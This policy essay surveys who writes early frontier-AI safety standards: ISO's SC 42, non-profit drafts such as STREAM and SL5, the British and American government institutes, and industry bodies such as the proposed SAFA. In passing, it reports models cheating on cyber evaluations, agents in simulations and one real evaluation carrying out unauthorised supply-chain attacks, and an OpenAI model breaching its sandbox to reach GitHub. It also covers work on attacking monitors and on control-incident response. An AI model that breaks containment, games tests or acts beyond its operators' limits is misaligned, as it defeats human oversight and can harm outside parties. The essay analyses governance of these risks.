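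The limit also restricts the developer. Training one model across several sites requires moving a lot of data between them, and anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible.

The Berkeley profile is less prescriptive. Its nine minimum steps include setting risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks and revisiting all the steps before each major decision to develop or release a model. The profile also quotes NIST's advice that work should stop safely where catastrophic risks are present. This guidance is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, but developers still set their own thresholds, so the profile doesn't supply the shared risk levels that Cihon wanted either.

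Entries in the AI Standards Lab's catalogue are even less prescriptive. One on training data, for example, says that a developer *can* document how it collected, labelled and maintained a dataset, and explains what this achieves. A standards committee could start drafting a requirement by copying the entry and changing "can" to "shall".

### Publishing a rule before anyone is sure of it

Universities and non-profits can publish a requirement even when they doubt it will work. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to screen all outside data for content designed to attack an AI system, such as poisoned training examples. They admit that the best available detection does not work against sophisticated attackers and may never work well enough. They would therefore require laboratories to isolate new data until software and people have checked it, and to invest in better detection. They list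 the issue among their open questions and write that new evidence may change the requirements.

SC 42 could put a tentative rule into a technical specification, but a costly rule that its own drafters doubt would probably have difficulty passing the ballot. A working group might study the rule as a preliminary item, but probably only people close to the committee would try it. If a non-profit publishes the rule as a draft, any laboratory can try it and report what went wrong.

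Gipiškis and colleagues label measures "Experimental" where the literature shows an effect but the drawbacks are poorly understood. The label matters in Europe because the European Commission's request for AI standards defines the state of the art as accepted good practice based on consolidated findings, and excludes research that is still experimental. A committee can therefore see which measures are ready for a European standard and which need more research.

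Authors can also withdraw a rule without asking anyone. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to contain "errors or omissions that we will not endorse in the future". But early standards seem to grow more than they shrink. The main changes the Berkeley team lists for version 1.1 are new terminology, added resources and more risks, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. None of them withdraws earlier advice.

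Early standards are also cheap to withdraw only while developers have spent little on compliance. A developer can drop a reporting criterion from its next model report at no cost. The SL5 standard, however, deliberately begins with secure buildings and specialised hardware because they take years to put in place. If the task force later changed a building requirement, a laboratory that had followed the draft would be left with a building designed to the old one.

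Cihon wanted proof-of-concept work on securing compliance as well as on the text of a standard, and STREAM makes a modest start. Anyone can grade a published report against STREAM without the developer's permission, and a poor grade may embarrass the company. A developer can withhold sensitive details from publication and still get full credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. This all depends on developers publishing reports, so it would not cover research that a laboratory keeps to itself.

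### Signs of use

The evidence that these documents influence other writers is much stronger than the evidence that developers follow them. The comparison of STREAM with three model reports cannot show adoption, because developers published all three before STREAM existed. The Berkeley team ran its own trials, so the results show only that the people who wrote the guidance can use it. Laboratory security staff helped with the SL5 standard, but a company can advise on a draft without committing to meet the standard.

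The AI Standards Lab's work is hard to trace by design. Gipiškis and colleagues put most of their text in the public domain and wrote it so that committees could paste it directly into standards and codes of practice, with or without credit.

Official bodies sometimes openly cite a non-profit's work. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, refers readers to an example protocol that METR wrote. Non-profits also draw on official work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR released it into the public domain, so a company can copy it and fill in the blanks.

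The researchers who wrote these standards don't expect voluntary use to be enough. In Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team called on governments to make standards of this kind mandatory and give regulators the means to enforce them. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out foreign spies, and think the state may have to help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach the level defined in the RAND report.

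### Where the process breaks down

Critics of a non-profit's draft have no right to a reply or an appeal, unlike critics in SC 42. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for organisations that test AI models, wrote AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. After Bak-Coleman criticised the group in a first post, people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1 as their answer. He then objected to the rules themselves in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). In his reading, the check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also reads the rules as requiring evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly barring control by one.

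The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, and that payment not depend on the findings. These conditions would rule out the crudest conflicts of interest, but evaluators could still fear that they won't be invited back after a harsh report, a problem Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address either. The Forum may well fix some of the gaps he found, but it doesn't have to, and there is no committee he could take the matter to.

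Universities and non-profits that write standards depend on AI developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. How much this affects a standard depends on its subject. Anyone can test STREAM on published reports, but writing a standard on how to test an unreleased model requires access to the model, and writing the SL5 standard required knowing how laboratories run their networks.

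The usual proposal is to settle the terms of an evaluation beforehand. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes agreements that would set out an evaluator's access rights, legal protection and independence, along with a process for requesting more access if the evaluator finds something unexpected. The agreements would also protect the developer's security and intellectual property, which are legitimate reasons for some control. The paper also proposes rotating evaluators so that none grows too close to a company. Rotation may reduce familiarity, but if the company picks each new evaluator, it might still pass over organisations known for harsh findings.

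Universities and non-profits may lack the money to maintain the standards they write. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the European taskforce proposal, and the SL5 Task Force worked as a project inside a charity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for funding independent AI assessments called philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. It recommended a common fund paid for by the frontier AI companies, perhaps started by the Frontier Model Forum. Such a fund would make assessors less dependent on any one company, but the industry would still be paying them.

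Limited staffing already restricts what universities and non-profits cover. McCaslin and colleagues restricted version 1 of STREAM to chemical and biological benchmarks partly because they lacked the capacity to do more. The Berkeley team took more than a year to release version 1.1 of its own document, which CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls the "first annual update". SC 42 must review each standard by a set date, whereas a non-profit that intends to update its standard can do so only while it has the staff and funding.

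Work on the SL5 standard has continued. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists plans for a further version of the standard, guidance on implementing it and work with NIST on voluntary industry standards. Anyone may revise public-domain text, so a standard published that way can continue without its host, but whoever revises it would still need money and a reason to do so.

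Finally, nothing stops several groups from writing about the same subject, as has happened with outside evaluation of AI. Besides the AI Evaluator Forum's two texts, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published its member companies' practices, and the EU's AI Office held a workshop that led to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Fortune (2026) reported that another non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, had launched with a paper proposing graded levels of assurance for audits.

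Variety is useful while nobody knows the best method, but these documents also differ on when developers should use outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", while the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls on every frontier company to accept independent evaluators. A developer could follow the less demanding document and truthfully claim to follow published guidance on third-party assessment.

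Authors can limit overlap with existing standards by building on them. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 standard as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, so readers see only what is new. The Berkeley team published a table matching its guidance to other standards and laws, and Gipiškis and colleagues mostly left out measures that ISO and IEC standards already cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, went further by distilling voluntary standards and best practices into one framework in *Harmonizing AI Guidance*.

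None of these efforts obliges anyone to use the merged text, so governments may have to make the choice. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law on standards for the organisations that would verify AI systems, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. The experts will have several definitions to choose from, some written by the organisations that would carry out the audits.

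## How government AI institutes write early standards

A government AI institute, like a university, can start a draft without waiting for a ballot, but developers also let it test models before release, and its publications carry the name of a state. Kristina Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that this combination makes the institutes well suited to standards work. They have their own technical staff, already cooperate across borders, and can bring together a country's developers, academics and officials. When she wrote, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had institutes, and many people counted the EU's AI Office as a near equivalent. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds Germany, Brazil, Israel and China.

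### What testing teaches a drafter

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American institute test their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major American frontier developer now took part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The institute had completed more than 40 assessments by then. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar voluntary agreements.

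Government testers can also use information that others never see. AISI argues that they are uniquely able to build national security knowledge into their evaluations. For example, how a standard should define dangerous help with a chemical weapon depends partly on which steps real groups have failed at, and officials may know this from intelligence that no university could obtain.

Much of what the institutes have learned is about testing itself. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, and the American institute's research blog has a post on the same problem. AISI also found that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing budget changes how capable the agent appears and how fast the field seems to be moving. Two laboratories that give the same model different budgets could therefore place it on opposite sides of a capability threshold.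 A standard for such tests would have to fix the budget, or at least make testers report it, and include a check for cheating. These institutes now do much of the basic research that Cihon thought would have to come before a measurement standard.

AISI describes part of its job as turning research into best practices, standards and protocols, and persuading developers and other governments to use them. In November 2024 it published a template for part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The template covers the argument that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. In February 2025 AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse.

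In 2024, AISI also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Shared software can standardise a practice before anyone agrees on a written standard, since teams that run the same evaluation code with the same settings will at least score a model's answers the same way.

### Britain's programme of October 2026

On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper set out AISI's view of the new challenges facing frontier developers, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how AISI would develop those practices with industry and others. The practices would be voluntary, and formal standards could draw on them later. This matches the sequence Cihon suggested, with the early work done at a government institute.

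AISI's other work in 2026 helps explain the urgency. In July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their models. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI has also had an accident. During a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 23 October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. Any best practice on running dangerous tests would therefore apply to AISI too. It has practical experience that few standards writers can match, but it also has some interest in a rule that it can meet.

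Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records. Most of the leading developers have since done so. Other pressures surely contributed, but the request took little effort and didn't require a law.

AISI prefers voluntary practice, but that does not bind the UK government. In August AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On the day AISI published its programme, he announced amendments to a cyber security bill that would cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. Developers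 that help AISI write best practices may be drafting their own future legal duties, which could make them more guarded about what they agree to.

Three weeks earlier, other governments had asked for much more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the Dutch government published the text the next day, by then backed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and by the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing by companies before models are released, and enough access for qualified outside experts to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members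 to consider a new international institution that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Britain did not sign the leaders' statement, but the statement and Britain's programme still depend on each other to some degree. The statement is not binding and specifies neither tests nor thresholds. To make testing mandatory, a regulator would need a method that gives the same result when different testers apply it. AISI and its counterparts are among the few organisations working on such a method for unreleased models, but AISI cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

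### The American centre inside NIST

The American institute is part of NIST, so it works alongside people who have written technical guidance for decades. It was called the US AI Safety Institute in December 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with AISI. By June 2025 it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the name used in NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). It is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the title of its official NIST page.

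"Super intelligence", or SI, seems to be a new term for the same systems. When NIST announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it described the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The official page now has "commercial SI systems" in nearly the same sentence.

CAISSI has conflicting responsibilities. It develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, above all cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries, including for possible backdoors. At the same time, it represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and works with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance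 of international SI standards". Delegates from other countries in SC 42 might accept a test method from CAISSI if the science is good, but they have good reason to ask whom its drafts would favour.

One of its projects on agents aims to lower the barriers to adopting them in healthcare, finance and education, as GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reported in May 2026.

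Its guidance on the dangers of agents is more relevant here. On 16 October CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices, which NIST lists as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. They mainly concern organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The examples below come from accounts in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

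| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give each agent only the access its task needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and attack the controls before relying on them |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do, and place canaries that reveal an agent outside its bounds |
| Respond | Have shutdown policies for control failures and monitor outages, and preserve model weights for investigators |
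| Recover | Check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent |
| Report | Meet legal duties, and voluntarily share incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA |

The central term, "SI control incident", refers to an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cyber security incident, in which somebody attacks a system, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself.

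The word "uninstructed" limits what counts as a control incident. If an agent sends out private data because an attacker hid a command in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed. If the agent sends out the same data without being told to, because this helps it finish its task, the action can count as a control incident. An investigator therefore has to establish why the agent acted as well as what it did, which may be difficult if the model's reasoning is hard to read.

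CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The three agencies have written something close to the standard for safe research that Cihon doubted the market would produce. But the practices are voluntary, so the agencies have not supplied the missing incentive. The guidance also sets no common limit on risk. Under the guidance, an organisation should start or resume a training run only if its senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, so each developer still decides what is acceptable, as under ISO/IEC 42001.

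### Three groups of countries

Fort compared three groupings in which an institute could get other countries to accept its texts. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, which were ten mostly rich countries and the EU. The second either adds China to that group or includes only the American and Chinese institutes. The third and widest is SC 42, where an institute would advise its national body and perhaps supply an expert to a working group.

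She rated each on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), legitimacy (which requires broad participation and the endorsement of all relevant countries), and technical expertise.

| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards that fit | Fort's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Management processes; testing and measurement | Safety thresholds for frontier AI |
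| United States and China, with or without the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes that build trust | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces between systems | Shared methods for interpretability |

Fort argued that the Seoul signatories could agree quickly because they are a small group with similar views on risk and civil liberties. She expected China and the established standards bodies to resist the resulting standards, but hoped that other countries would copy them anyway because of the institutes' reputation. The signatories could also submit a finished text to SC 42. She wanted the institutes to keep the work consistent across all the groupings, which she did not see as rivals.

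Fort's legitimacy ratings are debatable. Fort rated talks between the US and China as more legitimate than an agreement among eleven signatories, despite expecting the talks to be private and to mostly exclude industry, civil society and poorer countries. The higher rating makes sense only if China's consent matters more than including everyone else. That view is defensible for frontier AI, since the two countries build so many of the leading models, but Fort could have argued for it more directly.

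SC 42's low mark for expertise also needs qualifying. Fort compared the institutes with national standards bodies, which are generalists, but SC 42's working groups can include specialists. If the institutes sent their own staff, as she recommends, the mark would have to rise.

Fort's interpretability example is also odd. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, and she notes that NIST listed it among the subjects that still need basic scientific work. The table thus assigns an immature subject to the grouping with the lowest marks for speed and expertise. She may have meant interoperability, since she assigns interface standards to SC 42 because systems from different countries must work together.

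### What the institutes' network has done since

The institutes now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members, about as many as Fort's Seoul group. AISI's blog outlines the network's work. In July 2025 AISI reported on an international exercise to test agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats. In February 2026 the network published a post on what its members agreed about evaluations and which questions remained open. Its members met again in Seoul in July to continue outlining best practice.

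This record supports the high mark for expertise, since joint tests require people who can run them. The evidence on responsiveness is encouraging but limited. The network reported areas of consensus 21 months after the Seoul Declaration and returned to the subject five months later, which is much faster than SC 42 was with ISO/IEC 42001. But best practice on evaluation commits a government to far less than a standard does, so the speed may be due more to the type of document than to the group that wrote it.

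The network's subjects are a better test of Fort's argument. She thought the Seoul signatories could agree on safety thresholds because they share values and a similar tolerance for risk. She also thought the group was suited to setting standards for measurement and evaluation, and the titles of the network's posts are about those rather than thresholds. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's ability to attack computer networks even if they disagree about how much of that ability is too much.

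Events in September 2026 suggest that the Seoul signatories disagree. Of the eleven, at least five (Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the EU) backed the call for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. At least four (the United States, Britain, France and Japan) had not signed when Stanciuc reported on it. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly, on the day the Dutch government published the call, that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A group this divided over mandatory testing will have trouble agreeing on the score at which a developer must stop.

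Fort's second grouping has come no closer to producing a standard. In 2024 China had no formal institute for the Americans to talk to, though it now has one if CEPA's list is right. But CAISSI's remit is to look for malign behaviour in adversaries' systems, and in 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Three American agencies wrote the October incident practices without China, although those practices are close to the example Fort gave for this grouping.

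SC 42, meanwhile, gained ten participating members in roughly the year after Fort wrote, which strengthens its claim to legitimacy.

### Objections and replies

A government can redirect its institute. The American centre has had three names in under two years, and more than its name has changed. NIST said that the earlier testing agreements had been renegotiated to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce and the White House's AI Action Plan. In March, NIST (2026) listed focus areas for the centre that include supporting the adoption of AI at home and shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI. If a draft takes several years, the policy behind it could easily change before the draft is finished.

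But technical work has survived these changes better than one might expect. The British and American institutes tested o1 together in 2024, and in 2026, after the American institute had changed its name and priorities, they assessed the cyber capabilities of another model, Kimi K3. CAISSI's incident practices also deal with agents that escape their operators' control, which is a safety problem whatever the agencies call it. So a narrow text on testing or containment probably has a good chance of surviving a change of government, much better than that of a text on how much risk society should accept.

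Access to models is a weaker point for these institutes. In September 2026, the White House was reported to have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* traces the claim to Politico, which relied on two anonymous sources. AISI confirmed in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine states that the Trump administration had blocked all foreign testers, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

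On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident this would continue, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Defenders of voluntary access can cite NIST's report that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after research by the American centre in partnership with AISI. Developers have some reason to keep inviting testers who find flaws they can fix, but it is less certain that they would keep inviting testers who write a strict standard. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would put an American company in an awkward position if Washington had asked it to withhold the model.

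Money is less of a problem for drafting standards than for testing. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more people than it took to write STREAM. But Fort thought that most institutes would need more staff and a wider mandate before they could write standards, and that AISI's own mandate would have to change. Smaller institutes may rely on British and American test results, so a text from ten members could be based on evidence from only two. Some of AISI's leaders also came from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. She presumably understands both sides very well, but outsiders may question how independent AISI can be of either.

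The network's small membership leaves most countries without a say. Founding more institutes would help, although CEPA warns that developers could then face competing national standards. Fort instead proposed passing finished work to SC 42. When she wrote, every country with an institute was already a participating member of that committee, so each could submit a draft through its national body. Singapore has since done something similar with its proposal on testing generative AI.

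## Standards bodies founded by the AI companies

SC 42, the non-profits and the government institutes all depend on AI companies to let them examine unreleased models. The companies can test those models whenever they like. They also hold the records of what went wrong during development, and they employ many of the people who can interpret those records.

In an example from July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post its results, and one was to use GitHub, a public code-sharing site. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox and then used them to reach GitHub. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to follow an agent's whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something malicious.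 Anyone writing a standard for monitoring agents would need to know this, and outsiders learned it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

The companies will also have to follow whatever the standard requires. This makes them good at spotting rules that can't work in practice, but it also gives them a reason to object to workable rules that would be expensive. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of objection apart.

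### What the existing groups produce

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Its launch statement, *Our purpose*, called for further work on safety standards and evaluations and described the Forum as "one vehicle" for joint action. The Forum's main products are technical reports, such as guides to capability testing and outside assessment. These help developers learn how others run tests, but each member decides for itself what result would be too dangerous.

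MLCommons, an engineering consortium of technology companies and universities that produces benchmarks, released its safety benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. AILuminate sends a chat system thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime and weapons capable of mass casualties. Software judges the answers, and the system gets one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most of the grades depend on how often the system gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system, so they show its relative standing rather than whether its risk is acceptable. Because the benchmark tests answers to users, it would not detect a model that breaks out of a sandbox.

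OpenAI supports a newer group, the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for outside assessors. These criteria could help auditors apply a general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 more consistently, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

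### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful organisation on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away". He wanted an American body to decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities.

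Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that, under his proposal, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, every frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The industry would pay for the body, but most of its board members would be independent and it would answer to the US government. Hassabis also wanted it to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

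The proposal quickly won support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, preferred it to direct federal regulation. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under that plan, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American securities markets, would oversee the new body.

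The federal plan then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with the other two companies on Hassabis's idea, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The July endorsements were for a body answerable to the government, so they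 don't necessarily apply to SAFA.

In 李's account, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how laboratories should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, as the American government institute was then called, had the resources for increasingly complex tests. A CAISI director had also resigned in July after about three months in the job. But a second testing body could duplicate CAISI's work, and the group had not decided how the two would divide it.

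The group was considering people from both political parties to lead SAFA, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano surely has the expertise, but his board seat would tie him to one of the companies SAFA is meant to judge.

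### How closely the plan follows FINRA

The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), members' fees fund FINRA, which also licenses securities professionals, monitors markets for manipulation and resolves disputes.

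FINRA is private, but its authority comes from federal law. The Maloney Act of 1938 amended the Securities Exchange Act to let associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. With narrow exceptions, brokers must join FINRA to deal legally with the public. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and expulsion can put a broker out of business.

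| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act | None at first, a legal requirement later | None |
| Government supervisor | SEC | US government | None |
| Membership or testing | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary testing at first, then compulsory for frontier models in the US | Membership undecided |
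| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly the industry | Presumably the companies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No access to the US market, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |

The missing penalties matter most for rules that cost a developer more than it gains. In the earlier notation, a firm takes a precaution when the loss it avoids and the value of a certificate (*b* + *r*) exceed the cost *c*. Suppose a regulator catches violations with probability *p* and charges a fine *F*. The firm will then comply once

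*b* + *r* + *pF* > *c*.

If following a rule costs a developer $50 million more than it gains, and the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter violations. If SAFA imposes no fines, compliance depends on how much customers and governments value its approval.

FINRA may set *F* too low. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but applied the label to no firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from such criticism, but zero is a low number for a new power. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring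 the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot give SAFA the same powers as FINRA by agreement. They could sign a contract with penalties for breaking the rules, but it would not bind a developer that refused to sign. If they also agreed to delay their products, as Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown might require, they could face an antitrust challenge. Congress could solve both problems with a statute, which would bring SAFA much closer to FINRA than the present plan does.

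### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document is voluntary, with no penalties or supervising agency. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that these controls work. An external auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

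The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. But the accord has no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test. It doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or which methods to use, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor and keep the report private. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

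Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to setting minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance. An auditor hired in December might therefore wait a month for standards to check against. It is unclear whether the companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

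SAFA could fill part of this gap, since its founders want it to accredit auditors. But the two groups have different members. Meta signed the accord, yet 李 reports that SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave Meta out. The companies may end up writing overlapping standards in the two groups.

### The dispute over self-regulation

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the new body running within months, ideally before the end of the year. ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months, though founding an organisation is easier than getting dozens of countries to accept a text. Hassabis also argued that large-scale tests need substantial computing resources and world-class staff, so most of the money would likely have to come from industry. The National Law Review adds that developers know things that regulators may not, and that detailed government rules on every safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

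Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept. Strict standards from such a body could spread abroad if access to the American market depended on them, as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. The standards would not apply to a model that a government builds for its own military.

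Some critics reject self-regulation altogether. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it "not viable", and Bill Gates said it was not enough for AI, as Stan reported. In November 2026, a group convened by California's governor recommended that the state, not companies, set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but he wants independent audits of compliance and a clear plan for making the rules mandatory. His objection applies directly to SAFA, because the companies have dropped the government oversight that would have made the move to mandatory rules easier.

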